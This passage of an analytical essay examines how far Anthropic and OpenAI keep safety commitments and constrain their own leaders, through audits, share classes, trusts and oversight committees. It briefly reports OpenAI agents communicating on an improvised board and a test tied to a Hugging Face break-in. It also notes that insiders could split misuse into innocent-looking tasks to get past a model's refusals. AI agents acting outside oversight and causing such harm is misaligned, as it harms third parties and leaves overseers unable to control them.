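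Anthropic announced that ban publicly, so it almost certainly turned customers away. The amount is Anthropic's own estimate, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially by making distillation harder for Chinese developers, so the company may have given up these customers partly out of self-interest.

Anthropic has also said that it had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid setting off a race. If so, it gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT, which gained 100 million weekly users within about a year. But Anthropic was small and had little computing power, so it might not have been able to serve a mass market anyway. The restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is easier to confirm, because the partners and the flaws they found were real, but nobody knows how much an ordinary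 release would have earned.

These sacrifices are plausible and support the same conclusion as the Pentagon dispute, but they are weaker evidence because Anthropic chose which ones to mention. A company that gave up money in five of a hundred decisions could give the same account as one that did so in fifty.

### Scoring many promises at once

Systematic audits avoid this problem by setting the list of promises in advance. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which included testing their models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

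OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Weak security matters especially for concentration of power, because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model without its owner's restrictions.

A zero on this commitment, however, means only that the company had published nothing that earned a point. It doesn't prove that the company's security was bad. Such a score measures openness as much as conduct until companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

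The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 draws on expert judgement as well as documents. A panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C plus, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential disasters. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, the Pentagon dispute and OpenAI's pause.

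An average can also hide whether a company kept the one promise that mattered. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps the nine that cost it nothing, and breaks the expensive one. It scores 90%. A second company keeps the expensive promise but neglects the paperwork for four of the others, so it scores 60%. Yet the second company has given better evidence that it would give up profit to keep power spread out.

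The scores also don't account for promises that a company has withdrawn. If Anthropic follows its current safety policy perfectly, an auditor who checks its conduct against that policy will give it full marks, even though the company used to promise more. To account for the change, the auditor would also have to score the company against the old wording and ask whether circumstances justified changing it.

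### The White House Accord

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

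These dates make the Accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company is supposed to have an auditor by January 1. They also come a year before Illinois requires audits. But a company that missed a deadline would break no law, whereas a developer covered by the Illinois law can't withdraw from it.

The first deadline requires little new work from Anthropic, which already works with outside evaluators, or from OpenAI, which has endorsed annual audits. It requires more from xAI, another signatory, which produced only a draft by an earlier voluntary deadline. Any of the six companies would find the commitment harder to keep if an auditor advised it to hold back a model while a competitor was releasing its own, and it would be free to ignore that advice.

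## Whether the companies limit their own power

A company that can ignore its auditor still governs itself. Leaders who fear concentrated power could go further and give people outside the company the right to stop them.

Amodei has called AI companies "the next tier of risk". According to Angelo, he also said in an interview that their leaders' power had concentrated "almost by accident" and that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with it. Accident may explain how Amodei came to lead such a powerful company, but before selling shares to the public, Anthropic deliberately wrote the rules that keep him and his co-founders in control.

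### What it would take

A company can bind itself only if people outside its leadership can remove its leaders and insiders can't change the rules by themselves. The outsiders also need to see how staff use the company's strongest models, including unreleased ones.

Legal power to stop a company's abuses is worth little if outsiders rarely notice them. Suppose outsiders notice 20% of serious abuses and can stop 90% of those, so that they stop 18% of all serious abuses. Perfect legal powers would raise this only to 20%, while noticing twice as many abuses would raise it to 36%.

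Outsiders whom nobody can remove are also a danger. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm selling the ice cream in Israel. Unilever's value fell by billions of dollars, and it responded by giving that firm permanent rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and brought about the result they had tried to prevent.

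### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
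| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |

The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It had four in October, including Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not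 an AI safety body.

The trust is entitled to pick four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of those four seats was empty from May until at least early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. An outside body can therefore lose its majority by being slow to fill a seat.

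The founders' share decides the other three seats and most other shareholder votes. A majority of the founders controls it, so four people can direct 50.1% of the vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the other shareholders decide. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. If only three founders were left, two could direct it.

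KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that nobody can replace all the directors in one election. The trust's share has no end date.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, and would keep about $4 billion. Together they own roughly 10% of the company and would own about 2% after fulfilling the pledge, but they would still control 50.1% of the vote. The pledge addresses Amodei's worry that enormous fortunes buy political influence, but it does not reduce his influence over Anthropic.

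### Who can overrule the trust

A supervisory body is a weak check if those it supervises can dismiss it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. Fried confirmed in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He liked this "kill switch" because it would discourage the trustees from going too far.

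The power to dissolve the trust was hard to inspect. The company's charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so loops inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares can vote. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders' share means that the people best placed to overrule the trust are now the people it supervises.

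Requiring the employees' agreement still provides some check, because founders who wanted to override the trust would have to persuade a workforce that includes many people who joined Anthropic for its mission. But employees also own stock and tend to admire the people who hired them, so they are not a substitute for outsiders.

### Two readings of founder control

Founder control can protect a cautious company from impatient investors. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, this was the purpose of giving Anthropic's founders extra votes. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back a model reduced that by 10%, the company would lose about $1.7 billion, and some shareholders would want to elect directors who would release the model. The founders' share of the votes prevents them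 from doing so.

The same share also protects founders who want speed from investors who want caution. A pension fund that feared a catastrophe or the resulting lawsuits would have no more influence than a hedge fund that wanted faster releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. On this reading, the extra votes are an example of the concentrated power that makes him uncomfortable.

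The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology better than the trustees do, and no founder can use the share alone, which is an improvement on the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI in 2017. But Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need only two of the other five founders to make a majority. Daniela also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires the members of that committee to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

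I think the need for a shield is a good argument against giving investors control, but a weaker one for giving it to the founders. Anthropic could have given the 50.1% vote to the trust, or given the founders only a veto over takeovers and changes to the mission, which would be enough to block other people's decisions. The best reply is that a trust with every vote would be another Ben & Jerry's, and that two bodies can check each other. This reply works only as long as the founders can't overrule the trust with their employees' help.

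Anthropic's founders are more constrained than some of their competitors. Mark Zuckerberg has for years held around 60% of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller share of the company, and Musk has long held a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Neither man answers to an outside trust that elects most of the board. But Zuckerberg's votes come from his shares, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them, while an Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep an equal say over the controlling vote.

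### OpenAI's foundation

No founder of OpenAI has a share like this. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the business. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put these rights into an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), an elected official who supervises charities. The foundation must give that official 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own control or change the company's mission. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

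OpenAI's notice requirement gives the state three weeks to object, though not a veto. No public official has a comparable role in Anthropic's trust, so OpenAI's structure is better at stopping insiders from quietly rewriting the rules.

The agreement also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. Delaware News (2025) lists the same condition among those Delaware's attorney general obtained. Anthropic's directors, in contrast, must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests.

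The foundation's supervision is weak because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so they supervise themselves. The foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the foundation about $10 billion meant for charity. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, said of the directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

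Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found that two directors who had recently joined both the foundation's and the company's boards also ran companies that OpenAI's website features as customers. It complained that only one person, Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, although OpenAI had promised a second within a year. OpenAI has since appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to the foundation's board. OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the promised second director.

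Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the foundation's control lowers the price investors will pay in a share offering.

### A chief executive who wants to skip a test

Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model before Anthropic had finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires him to leave that decision to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The scaling policy has a rule that the board and the trust must both approve, but it might not apply, because he could release the model without citing the risks that rivals create.

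The directors could dismiss Amodei, and the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. With one seat empty, the vote could end three to three. Amodei couldn't break a tie on a matter in which he had a conflict of interest, but a tied motion to dismiss him would presumably fail anyway.

A dismissal might not last, either. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, but staff could use the same threat to reverse a dismissal over safety. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and if Mowshowitz is right, they could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

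OpenAI now has a more precise check than dismissing its chief executive. An internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own standards. Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Outsiders don't know which models were involved or how serious the problems were, but the committee's use of its power is better evidence that the check works than the formal power alone would be. For this case, OpenAI's arrangement is the stronger of the two.

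It depends on the committee finding out in time, since Altman would not need to defy a committee that never learned the relevant facts. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on their improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures. It also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any staff to help them oversee the company.

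### Insiders who use a model for themselves

The power to halt a release doesn't help when no one wants to release anything. In February 2026, Anthropic published tools for industries such as sales and finance, and investors responded by selling software shares. Angelo puts the losses at a trillion dollars. Anyone who knew the date in advance could have made a lot of money by betting against software companies.

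An executive with an unreleased model could ask it which firms the next product would hurt, or which arguments and donors would persuade each member of a committee to oppose an AI bill. This would give a few people an advantage that their opponents couldn't match or see, though it falls well short of a coup.

Anthropic's trust is entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Staff could abuse a model inside the company without transferring it, so the transfer requirement would not alert the trustees. The trustees could replace directors who tolerated the abuse, but only if they learned of it some other way, perhaps from a whistleblower.

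OpenAI's committee has the same problem, and the company has also not said publicly how broadly it interprets the committee's authority over "safety and security". OpenAI's main safety framework applies to internal models, but its critical thresholds concern biological and chemical research, hacking and AI research. A model could plan a lobbying campaign without reaching any of them. OpenAI's newer framework, written to comply with California law, exposes the company to penalties, but it mostly covers models used outside the company.

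Existing law prohibits some of this conduct, such as bribery and many kinds of insider trading. Prosecutors still need evidence, and the logs belong to the company. Claude might refuse to help, but insiders could divide a project into tasks that each look innocent, or use a version not trained to refuse.

Amodei's proposed promise that no individual will use large amounts of computing power without accountability comes closest to addressing this. The trust's right to elect directors and the founders' share do not address it. A company could do so by recording every large internal job and letting someone who answers to the trust or the foundation read the records.

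The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to accept could do this work if their checks also covered political and financial misuse. They would also need to report to people who can act on their findings. Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its board, and OpenAI's foundation can replace all of OpenAI's board, so either company could start sending them these reports without changing its ownership.
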